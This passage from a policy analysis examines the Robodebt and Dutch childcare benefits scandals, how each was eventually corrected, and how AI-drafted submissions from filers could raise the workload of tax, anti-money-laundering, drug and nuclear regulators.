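The people who brought these cases were also unusual because they had realised that their debts might be wrong, even though the notices didn't explain how the department had calculated them.

In mid-2018, a ruling led the Department of Social Services to ask a private law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful. In draft advice that August, the firm said it wasn't. The department never asked for a final version and didn't act on the draft.

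### The Masterton and Amato cases

Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised Human Services in March 2019 that the debt had no legal basis. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping this would end the case, rather than argue for averaging and risk a public defeat. It had done much the same after losing in the tribunal.

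This time it also followed its lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government. In September 2019, he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. That was 13 months after the Clayton Utz draft and almost five years after the first internal warning.

The Solicitor-General's advice led the government to settle the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not satisfy an official that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister for government services announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The scheme had run for about four and a half years, since its pilot began in April 2015.

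The government conceded before a Federal Court judge had to decide a contested case about Robodebt, though people often say the court struck the scheme down. The threat of a public ruling on the method itself seems to have mattered most. The government learned little from the court cases that tribunal members and its own lawyers hadn't already told it, but the cases made it much harder to deal with each complaint quietly. They also depended on claimants being willing to sue and having legal help.

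### Counting the debts and refunds

Claimants started a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on their claim for unjust enrichment, which alleged that it had kept money it had no right to. The government then promised to refund all payments on debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel whatever people still owed on them.

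The refunds came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission puts the total debts written off at A$1.751 billion. According to Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, the scheme unlawfully raised a total of A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, so adding the refunds to the write-offs would probably count the same debts twice.

The number of people affected also depends on who is counted. The figure of 381,000 covers people who had paid something back, while the figure of 433,000 includes people who hadn't. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims without explaining the number.

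None of these totals is the number of people who owed nothing. The government cancelled every debt based on averaging, including those of people it had overpaid, because it couldn't identify those people without the pay records it had stopped collecting.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million on top of the refunds. The claimants later returned to court with evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. That evidence helped raise the compensation to A$587 million, about five times the original settlement, although many people had waited eight years or more for it.

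### What the inquiries could establish

The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government, with a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Such an inquiry can compel people to hand over emails written at the time, which helps it establish who received which warning and when, but it is less able to show what would have happened if people had acted differently. If the ombudsman had published his doubts in 2017, ministers might have stopped the scheme or dismissed his report as they had the newspaper coverage.

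Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that Robodebt formed part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio that year. The lawyer's advice in 2014 was a single sentence containing the word "may", and a busy official could have missed its importance.

But the central finding doesn't depend on hindsight, because the policy officer identified the fault before the launch and predicted the trouble in the tribunals. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017 and could hardly believe the department was doing it.

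Individual officials' intentions are harder to judge. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. The Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). It reversed that decision after an official inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

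On 11 March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials about the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

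In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the NACC report rejects key findings against him. The NACC and the Royal Commission did disagree about him, even though they relied on many of the same documents. But the NACC considered only whether six people had acted corruptly during particular events. It didn't re-examine whether the scheme was lawful or accurate, so clearing Morrison doesn't cast doubt on the evidence about averaging.

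### Reforms still missing in 2026

The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations of its own. It said the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's proposals on Cabinet submissions and on how agencies respond to the ombudsman. These changes should make it harder to hide legal advice, and hiding it was a large part of what went wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear way to seek review. It suggested giving a public body the power to audit the systems that make these decisions. An auditor who could test real files might have found the averaging error before a claimant sued.

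Australia still had no such framework in November 2026. The Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting the public in January 2025 but had set no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain those decisions and offer a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill.

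The same report describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, about a tool that sets older people's level of home care. The centre says the tool often underestimates what they need, and that the government doesn't let its assessors correct the result.

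## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and what corrected both schemes

During the Robodebt years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its risk model, which learned from past cases, only selected applications for officials to check. The model discriminated, and the affair has become a standard example of a harmful government algorithm, but a repayment rule unrelated to AI probably cost parents far more.

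### How a €300 shortfall became a €10,800 debt

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of what they pay for registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the share as up to 96% for low-income families and a third for high-income families. The tax authority pays the money in advance and works out the final amount later, so even honest parents may have to return some of it.

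Until October 2019, the tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't show she had paid her own share of the childcare costs in full had no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should add €1,200 but pay only €900, so the nursery receives €11,700. A proportional rule would cut the benefit to 90% of €11,700, and they would return €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to return €10,800. If $C$ is the yearly cost, $P$ is what the parents can prove they paid and $s$ is the share the benefit covers, then

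$$\text{proportional debt} = s\,(C-P), \qquad \text{all-or-nothing debt} = s\,C$$

The second debt is $C/(C-P)$ times the first, or 40 times in this example. The rule was most disproportionate for the smallest errors, since a family €100 short would still owe €10,800 instead of €90. It also hit poorer families hardest, as a richer family with the same costs and a one-third benefit would owe €4,000.

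A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect. Once officials had labelled a parent a fraudster, they needed only a debt above €3,000 to find intent or gross negligence without checking, which barred her from repaying in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The authority also had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to demand too much.

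### What the risk model did

The tax authority built the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with ones that had turned out wrong. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. According to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister, the model scored each month's applications, and the 100 with the highest scores went to an official who didn't know why they had scored high.

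One of the model's factors was whether the applicant was Dutch. Nationality is somewhat relevant, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But a French mother registered in Utrecht has the same right to the benefit as a Dutch one, yet the model could give her a higher score. The data protection authority said a factor based on the right to the benefit, including residence status, would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

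*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) says the tax authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Their second nationality mattered in the tax authority's fraud investigations, which did not depend on the model.

The model probably did not bring most victims to the tax authority's attention. The data protection authority could confirm that the model used nationality only for March 2016 to October 2018. At 100 applications a month, the model selected about 3,000 in that time, from a scheme that paid more than half a million households a year. Even 100 a month from 2013 to 2019 would be only 8,400, while the state has recognised over 43,000 parents as victims. According to a newspaper investigation, nearly half of those parents may not have been victims,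 but the rest would still far outnumber the applications the model selected.

Good evidence shows unequal treatment across the whole scheme. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks. This figure covers every kind of check, so the model can't account for the whole difference. The nationality factor also did not affect the many parents of foreign descent who are Dutch citizens.

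### Investigations of whole groups

Officials also investigated groups of parents together. If they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could stop the benefits of all its clients before looking at each family. They also searched their databases by nationality. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of every Ghanaian applicant. The data protection authority put their number at 6,074, including some who also had Dutch nationality. The authority found no evidence in the records of such searches that nationality helps to detect organised fraud.

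Staff did this with ordinary database queries. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) likewise stresses that the scandal extended well beyond the algorithm to the tax authority's whole way of working.

If the model had picked 100 applications a month at random, it would have treated Dutch and foreign parents equally, but a parent who was €300 short would still have owed €10,800. If the law had allowed proportional debts, a parent whom the model unfairly picked would still have been harmed by a check and a frozen payment, but would not have faced a debt of that size.

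Officials reviewed every application the model picked. Their review did little good because they didn't know the reason for the score, and the courts interpreted the law as leaving no room for leniency.

### From the first warnings to the fines

In 2012 the data protection authority advised the government to stop recording the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. The tax authority didn't finish deleting this data until June 2020. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the clients of one childminding agency and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament saw it only in late 2020.

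The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017, in a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Unlike his Australian counterpart that year, he identified the fault correctly, but he couldn't make the state compensate the families. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the parents' cases, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers and documents. The affair became widely known in 2018.

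Meanwhile, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled against parents for years by upholding the all-or-nothing reading of the law. On 23 October 2019 it ruled that the law allowed a proportional calculation. Parliament hadn't changed the law, so the court could have ruled this way sooner, as it acknowledged in a 2021 review of its own rulings.

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned in December 2019. On 17 December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report also criticised parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election in which the prime minister's party again won the most seats.

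The data protection authority's investigation was slow, partly because the tax authority misled it. The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017. That July, the head of the tax authority said his organisation held no data on applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The tax authority did not correct these statements until April 2019. Later, despite three extensions, it did not answer a request for information until the data protection authority ordered it to comply.

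In November 2021, the data protection authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million: €750,000 for keeping records of second nationalities, and €1 million each for using nationality in the model and in fraud investigations. In April 2022, it imposed a further €3.7 million fine over a register of fraud suspicions that covered more than 244,000 people. Because the finance minister had to pay, the fines mostly moved money within the state, and the published findings probably mattered more.

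A second parliamentary inquiry, with stronger powers and a wider remit, reported in February 2024. It concluded that lawmakers, the government and the courts had failed to protect people, and warned that such a failure could happen again.

The data protection authority has supervised the tax authority more closely since mid-2024, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026). The Ministerie van Financiën's briefing note *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that in August 2025, seven years after nationality was removed from the childcare model, the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its other selection tools against rules that include the EU's limits on automated decisions.

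### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. About 69,000 people had applied by the end of 2023, and the state recognised over 43,000 of them as victims. The government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) says that all the victims had received their main assessment by February 2026. The average payment was above €40,000, which implies a total of at least €1.7 billion.

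Claims for further damage, such as the loss of a home or job, are moving much more slowly. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that by March about 19,000 parents had filed such a claim and 3,300 had received compensation. Another committee had a queue of about 9,000 parents that would have taken 15 years to clear, so the government asked those parents to choose one of two faster routes based on standard amounts. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September one of these routes was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo, is the minister who has to speed this up.

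Some of the delay is hard to avoid. An agency needs only a record of what it took to refund a debt, but for a claim over a lost house, it must decide whether the debt caused the loss. The government also made the process harder by giving parents a different office for each part of their case. In February, about 7,400 parents had objections pending against their main assessment, and some wouldn't sign a settlement for further damage until the state had dealt with their objection. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports on an October bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for the support parents get from municipalities.

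The state may also have spent much of its effort on parents who weren't victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that, by their estimate, the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry isn't asking for any money back. NRC also saw internal emails and memos showing that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about the wrongful recognitions, which delayed help for real victims.

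A recent court case shows how such a mistake could happen. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family that received more than €690,000 because the state assumed it had stopped their benefit without warning. But the tax authority's register of letters showed that it had repeatedly asked the mother for proof. Government auditors did not check the register's reliability until 2025. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and will probably appeal.

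Other court rulings could add to the state's compensation costs. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children, who had received €6,000 to €8,000 each and whose mother had already received €197,092. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling. Three members of parliament questioned the government about it the following week (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

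### Why correction took so long

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Fixed averaging formula that created debts | Self-learning risk model that chose whom to check, alongside group investigations and an all-or-nothing repayment rule |
| First warning | November 2014, from a policy officer | 2012 on second nationalities; March 2017 on a group investigation |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2018 for nationality in the model; June 2019 for nationality searches; October 2019 for the repayment rule |
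| Who forced it | Claimants who sued, and the Solicitor-General's advice | Parents, the ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament and the Council of State |
| Compensation | A$746 million in refunds and A$587 million in settlements | At least €30,000 each for over 43,000 parents, with further claims still open |
| Remaining faults in late 2026 | No general legal framework for automated decisions | Slow compensation; tax authority still under closer supervision |

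One explanation for the delay is that victims were isolated. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and Dutch parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Isolation explains why so many people lost or gave up, but not why the schemes continued once their faults were public. Australian newspapers described the wrong debts almost three years before the government stopped averaging. In the Netherlands, group investigations made isolation easier to overcome, because families at the same childminding agency had the same complaint at the same time.

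Suppressed legal advice explains more of the Australian delay than of the Dutch one. Australian officials hid or ignored warnings that averaging was unlawful, and the government gave in soon after the Solicitor-General confirmed it. The Dutch tax authority also suppressed Palmen's memo, which probably delayed compensation for the families in the group investigation. But it didn't need to hide advice about the all-or-nothing rule, because the highest administrative court upheld the rule.

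Deference by the courts describes the Dutch case much better than the Australian one, where several tribunal members ruled against income averaging but the department kept using it.

None of the three explains both cases well. However, both agencies had a financial stake in finding that people owed them money. Robodebt was meant to produce large savings, and the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection had to pay for itself. This can't be the whole cause, because plenty of agencies with savings targets don't cause a scandal, but it helps explain why warnings from staff at both agencies had so little effect.

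### Why correction came at all

The pressure that ended both schemes came largely from people who didn't rely on the agency's system. Claimants had payslips, parents had bank statements, and judges could compare these with the law. This supports the argument that an agency's loss of independence matters less if courts, journalists and parliaments remain independent.

Several outside checks failed before the two schemes were corrected. The Australian ombudsman accepted the department's account of why Robodebt's calculation was lawful, and the Dutch Council of State upheld ruinous debts for years, although neither used the calculation or the risk model in its own work. Dutch members of parliament had demanded a tough line on benefit fraud before some of them exposed its results. An outside body also needs its own evidence, the power to change the outcome and some willingness to doubt the agency.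 The Dutch ombudsman had the evidence in 2017, but the Council of State, which had the power, didn't use that power until 2019.

Neither case shows whether outside checks would still work if the outside bodies used AI too.

### Errors that are rarer and harder to see

Each scheme's fault affected many people in the same way, which made it easier to correct. A ruling against averaging one person's income undermined every other debt based on averaging, and the Council of State's new reading of the law applied to every parent with a shortfall.

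An LLM's errors may not have this advantage. Suppose an agency uses one to summarise 100,000 benefit claims a year, and in one of every 200 summaries it leaves out a document that would have changed the decision. That makes 500 wrong refusals, each with a different omission. If 5% of those people complain, an ombudsman gets 25 complaints that seem unrelated, mixed in with many from people whom the agency rightly refused. A claimant who wins in court corrects only one decision. An auditor who rechecks random claims against the original files may find a few of these errors, but she can't work out from them which other claims went wrong.

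A Dutch case from higher education suggests that even uniform faults can last a long time if each person sees only a small part of the pattern. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple set of rules that the student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to check whether students were entitled to their grants. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination, in which seemingly neutral criteria disadvantage one group, in this case students with a non-European background. A student who was checked couldn't have known this without comparing her case with thousands of others. The agency kept using the rules for more than two years after the childcare scandal brought down the cabinet, even though the scandal had given Dutch officials good reason to look for discrimination in their risk models.

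Parents also couldn't see the nationality factor in the childcare model, and it came to light because the data protection authority could demand internal records. This suggests that such powers can help expose less visible errors, but the findings were published more than three years after the tip. The tax authority had also deleted the results of some searches, so the data protection authority couldn't establish when the tax authority had stopped regularly counting applicants by nationality. An agency that doesn't keep its LLM's prompts and retrieved documents would leave an investigator with the same problem.

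The two scandals are not a representative sample of faulty systems, because both were harmful and visible enough for outsiders to expose them. Some systems are stopped earlier. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, includes a New Zealand model for predicting risks to children, which a minister halted after research during an ethics review raised serious concerns. Other systems may still be running with faults nobody has noticed, and known cases cannot show how many. To estimate the number, outside reviewers would have to recheck a random sample of past decisions without the agency's tool.

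## When filers and agencies both use AI

Companies, taxpayers and members of the public can draft their submissions with the same kind of LLM that an agency uses to read them. Each side saves time on a single document, but the agency can still have more work overall, because people send more when writing takes less time.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 filings a year and spends ten hours on each, or 10,000 hours in all. Filers start using AI, and the number of filings triples. The agency buys an AI tool that cuts review time by 40%, to six hours per filing. It now needs 18,000 hours, 80% more than before.

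To review three times as many filings in the same total time, an agency would need the tool to cut review time per filing by two-thirds, from ten hours to three hours and 20 minutes. A 40% cut is enough only if filings grow by no more than 67%. The time officials spend checking the AI's work also has to be counted. If AI cuts reading from ten hours to two, but an official then needs four hours to check the result, the agency saves 40%, not 80%.

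Filings can also get longer, and the agency and the filer can go through more rounds of questions and answers. If review time rises in proportion to each, and $n$, $\ell$ and $r$ are the growth factors for the number of filings, their length and the rounds, then a tool that saves a share $s$ of the time gives

$$\frac{\text{new workload}}{\text{old workload}} = n\,\ell\,r\,(1-s)$$

Because the factors multiply, growth of about 19% in each of the three would cancel out a 40% saving. An agency that counted only its filings would see 19% growth, which would not explain why its staff were still as busy as before.

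Extra rounds of questions and replies may be the hardest kind of growth to control. An agency can read duplicate filings once and return overlong ones, but its own questions often cause these rounds.

The extra work can also be worthwhile if it helps enough people. If 300 of the original 1,000 filings were justified and 900 of the current 3,000 are, the agency is helping three times as many people. If only 320 are, it is spending another 8,000 hours to help 20 more.

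### What effort used to show

Writing to an agency used to take enough time to discourage people with weak cases. If an appeal against a refused benefit takes $200 worth of effort and winning is worth $1,000, someone with a 50% chance of winning can expect $500, so she appeals. Someone with a 5% chance can expect only $50, so he doesn't. With 100 people like her and 900 like him, the agency gets 100 appeals, and half succeed.

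If an LLM cuts the effort to $2, all 1,000 people appeal and about 95 succeed. Effort no longer screens out weak cases, so the agency's staff must find the 95 themselves. But 45 of the winners wouldn't have appealed before, so effort was also keeping out people who were in the right.

The effort required also screened out claims unfairly. It deterred a claimant who was certain to win $100 but not a company with a 5% chance of winning $1 million, because an expected $50,000 pays for a lawyer. In the 1970s, Lowe's team found that most taxpayers in its sample whom the IRS had overcharged by post agreed to pay. An LLM might have helped them by drafting a reply.

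Ten thousand individually written letters about a proposed rule also used to show that thousands of people felt strongly enough to spend time writing. Form letters had weakened that signal long before LLMs, but officials could at least recognise a form letter.

### How more reports can carry less information

American banks must report transactions that look like money laundering to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They may be fined for failing to report a real case, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how this incentive can produce so many reports that investigators learn very little from them.

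In his model, a transaction is money laundering with probability $\alpha$. The bank monitors it and gets a high or low signal, which is correct with probability $\delta$. The bank then decides whether to file a report. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed one. The chance that a transaction is laundering, given the bank's signal, is

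$$\beta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\alpha(1-\delta)}{\alpha(1-\delta)+(1-\alpha)\delta}, \qquad \beta_{\text{high}} = \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha\delta+(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)}$$

In a made-up example, 1% of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal on 1,080 transactions, of which 90 (8.3%) are laundering. Of the 8,920 with a low signal, ten (0.11%) are laundering.

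In simplified form, the bank files a report when the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of reporting. If $q$ is the chance that the government uncovers an unreported case, $F$ is the fine and $c$ is the cost of a report, it files when

$$\beta\,q\,F > c$$

If unreported laundering has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered and the fine is $100,000, not reporting a transaction costs the bank about $833 on average when the signal is high and $11 when it is low. If a report costs $50, the bank reports only the 1,080 high-signal transactions. If the fine rises to $1 million, not reporting a low-signal transaction costs about $112 on average, so the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. Only 1% of those reports concern laundering, and investigators know no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

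Cheaper reports would have the same effect as higher fines. If an LLM cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank would report everything even at the original fine of $100,000. The reports would then cover all 100 laundering cases instead of 90, but investigators would have to look for them among 10,000 reports instead of 1,080. This example extends the model to a technology that didn't exist when Takáts wrote it, and assumes that the government keeps investigating as before.

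Takáts found that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. That fits the model, but prosecutors might also have been busy with other crimes. By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to report more, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspection may teach a bank to spot laundering better, which a larger fine doesn't do by itself.

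The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the US is still rising. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than 4.1 million for 2025, up 8% on the year before, but does not give the number that banks wrote with AI. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance products, forecasts that AI agents will cause a surge, but growth of 8% is far below the 67% that would cancel out a 40% saving in review time. FinCEN (2025) has clarified some reporting rules so that banks can concentrate on the reports that help investigators most.

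### AI-written comments on tax rules

GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) provides the clearest American example of AI-written submissions. In August 2023, the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which drew 44,821 public comments. Some commenters reported using AI to write theirs, and others complained that AI-written "spam" would drown out their concerns. That December, the two agencies proposed a rule on a tax credit for clean hydrogen. It drew 29,989 comments, and IRS officials attributed the volume to interest groups that gave their members templates.

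Nobody knows how many of these comments AI wrote. The summary of *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) describes the comments as "often" AI-generated. But GAO did not measure the share, and IRS officials said they had no way to identify AI-generated comments. The IRS therefore couldn't enforce a ban on them, though it could enforce one on things it can check, such as excessive length or citations to laws that don't exist.

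Officials told GAO that AI makes duplicate comments harder to spot, because it words the same point differently for each person. The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, and it helped with the digital asset rule. But the agency has used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because loading the comments takes so long that officials sometimes find it quicker to read them without it.

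At five minutes each, reading 44,821 comments would take about 3,700 hours, or a year's work for two people. The officials said they had enough staff at the time and the volume did not substantially delay either rule. This is evidence that AI-written comments are not yet overwhelming agencies. That may be less true for the next big rule, because the IRS has lost about a quarter of its workforce.

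Most proposed tax rules draw few comments. Of ten that GAO picked at random, one received 11,050 comments, but half received 11 or fewer. When a rule draws so few comments, the danger is that the IRS hears from too few people. GAO also heard concerns that well-resourced groups dominate the process. An LLM could help a shop owner understand a rule about accounting methods and tell the IRS how it would affect her.

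GAO accepts that AI makes commenting easier, but it did not test whether the people who used AI would have commented without it. The IRS could get some evidence by asking commenters whether they had commented on a rule before and whether AI helped them this time.

### Why agencies must answer significant comments

American law does not let an agency ignore comments because there are too many of them. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, generally requires an agency to consider the relevant points in the comments and respond to them when it issues the final rule. The agency doesn't have to agree with the comments, but a court can strike down the rule if the agency failed to answer a significant one, meaning roughly one that could require a change in the rule if it were correct.

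An agency's duty to respond depends on the content of the comments, not on how many people submit them. Ten thousand versions of the same argument need one answer, and so does a single engineer's comment pointing out that the hydrogen rule uses the wrong formula. IRS officials told GAO that unique comments count whether or not AI wrote them.

LLMs can increase both the number of comments an agency has to read and the number of distinct points it has to answer. An opponent of a rule can ask an LLM for 200 different objections, and even if 190 are worthless, an official has to work out which ten aren't. Some of the people GAO interviewed were already concerned that commenters use the process to prepare lawsuits rather than to inform the agency. If a rule will cost a company $1 million a week, delaying it for ten weeks saves the company $10 million, whether or not any of the objections succeed.

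There is still a good reason for the duty. If an agency could stop reading after the first thousand comments, it could miss the engineer's comment, and an industry group could ensure that it did by sending a thousand of its own on the first day.

### Drug applications drafted with AI

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA an application that includes summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested an LLM tool, AutoIND, on two past applications by the drug company Takeda. People had written the original versions, which the FDA had cleared.

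AutoIND drafted the summaries for one application in 3.7 hours (61 study reports, 18,870 pages) and for the other in 2.6 hours (58 reports, 11,425 pages). A person would have needed about 100 hours for each, according to an estimate based on Takeda writers' experience. The claimed 97% saving therefore compares a measured time with an estimated one, and it covers only the first draft, not the editing.

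An experienced regulatory writer gave the drafts overall quality scores of 69.6% and 77.9%. Factual correctness scored above 89% in every section, but emphasis scored only 7% and 37% in the toxicology summaries because the tool described the methods at length and underplayed the results. A toxicologist reading such a draft might overlook the study's effects on the animals.

AutoIND's drafts were also three to five times as long as those written by experts. If the company doesn't shorten them, the FDA has to read the extra pages. A company that wants a quick decision has a reason to edit, unlike a commenter who wants to delay a rule. An FDA reviewer might also ask Elsa for a shorter version, and that version could omit a result that the company's LLM had underplayed.

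Eser and colleagues report that AutoIND made no critical errors, but their findings contradict this. They had defined a critical error in advance as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. One of their examples was omitting the required analysis of the dose formulation, which checks what the animals were actually given, and AutoIND omitted it every time. The other was attributing a "no observed adverse effect level" incorrectly, and AutoIND assigned such levels to test-tube studies, where they don't belong.

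Only one person scored the drafts. The FDA never received them, so the study can't show whether AI-written applications take longer to review. The study used a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may well write shorter and more complete drafts. Weave, which sells AutoIND, and Takeda paid for the study, and some of its authors work for Weave. Neither company gains from admitting problems with length and omissions, so those findings are more believable than the claim about critical errors.

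### Agents that question each other

Much of the work in patent offices comes from repeated rounds of examination. An American applicant whose claims have been rejected can request continued examination, which puts the application back in the queue. Such applications took an average of 30 months in fiscal year 2024, when the patent office had a backlog of 793,824 unexamined applications. These figures, from *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), don't show how many applicants used AI. An LLM could add rounds by making each request easier to write, but AI could also remove some. In October 2025 the patent office began a pilot in which an AI tool lists up to ten relevant earlier documents before an examiner sees the application, which might prompt some applicants to narrow their claims sooner.

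Dave and colleagues, who focus mainly on nuclear power, propose letting AI agents handle much of the question-and-answer exchange between regulators and applicants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked more than 4,000 questions about a reactor design by the company NuScale, and a round of formal questions typically takes 60 to 90 days.

The company and the NRC would each have agents that search their own private files. The agents would exchange messages through a shared log that neither side could secretly alter. If the NRC's agent wanted a simple fact, such as an alarm setting, the company's agent would look it up and answer. If the answers revealed a real gap, the NRC's agent would draft a formal question, and an official would have to sign it before it went out. Officials could read every exchange and step in at any time.

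The paper estimates that answering 4,000 questions without AI costs $89 million and takes 42 months. If each side used AI separately, the work would cost $54 million to $73 million and take 21 months. With linked agents, the estimates are $21 million to $44 million and 15 months.

These savings come from a model, not a trial. The model's most important inputs are the shares of human work that AI would replace. Dave and colleagues estimated these themselves after looking at studies of consultants, programmers and other office workers. The middle scenario assumes that linked agents replace 72% of the human work on complex engineering questions, which accounts for 80% of the saving.

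The demonstration tested a much easier task, a mock review of a fault-detection tool that some of the authors had helped develop. The same team built the agents on both sides. The company's agent answered two questions about the tool's settings and performance in under two minutes. In another exchange, the NRC's agent identified missing test reports and drafted a formal question. Routine and standard questions account for only about $2.6 million of the $61 million saving in the middle scenario, so fast answers to simple questions are little evidence for the rest of the saving.

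The model also assumes that the NRC would still ask 4,000 questions, but an agent that can ask one at almost no cost might ask many more. In the middle scenario, linked agents cut the cost from $89 million to $28 million, so asking about 12,700 questions of the same mix would cancel the saving. In the most cautious scenario, roughly doubling the number of questions would cancel it.

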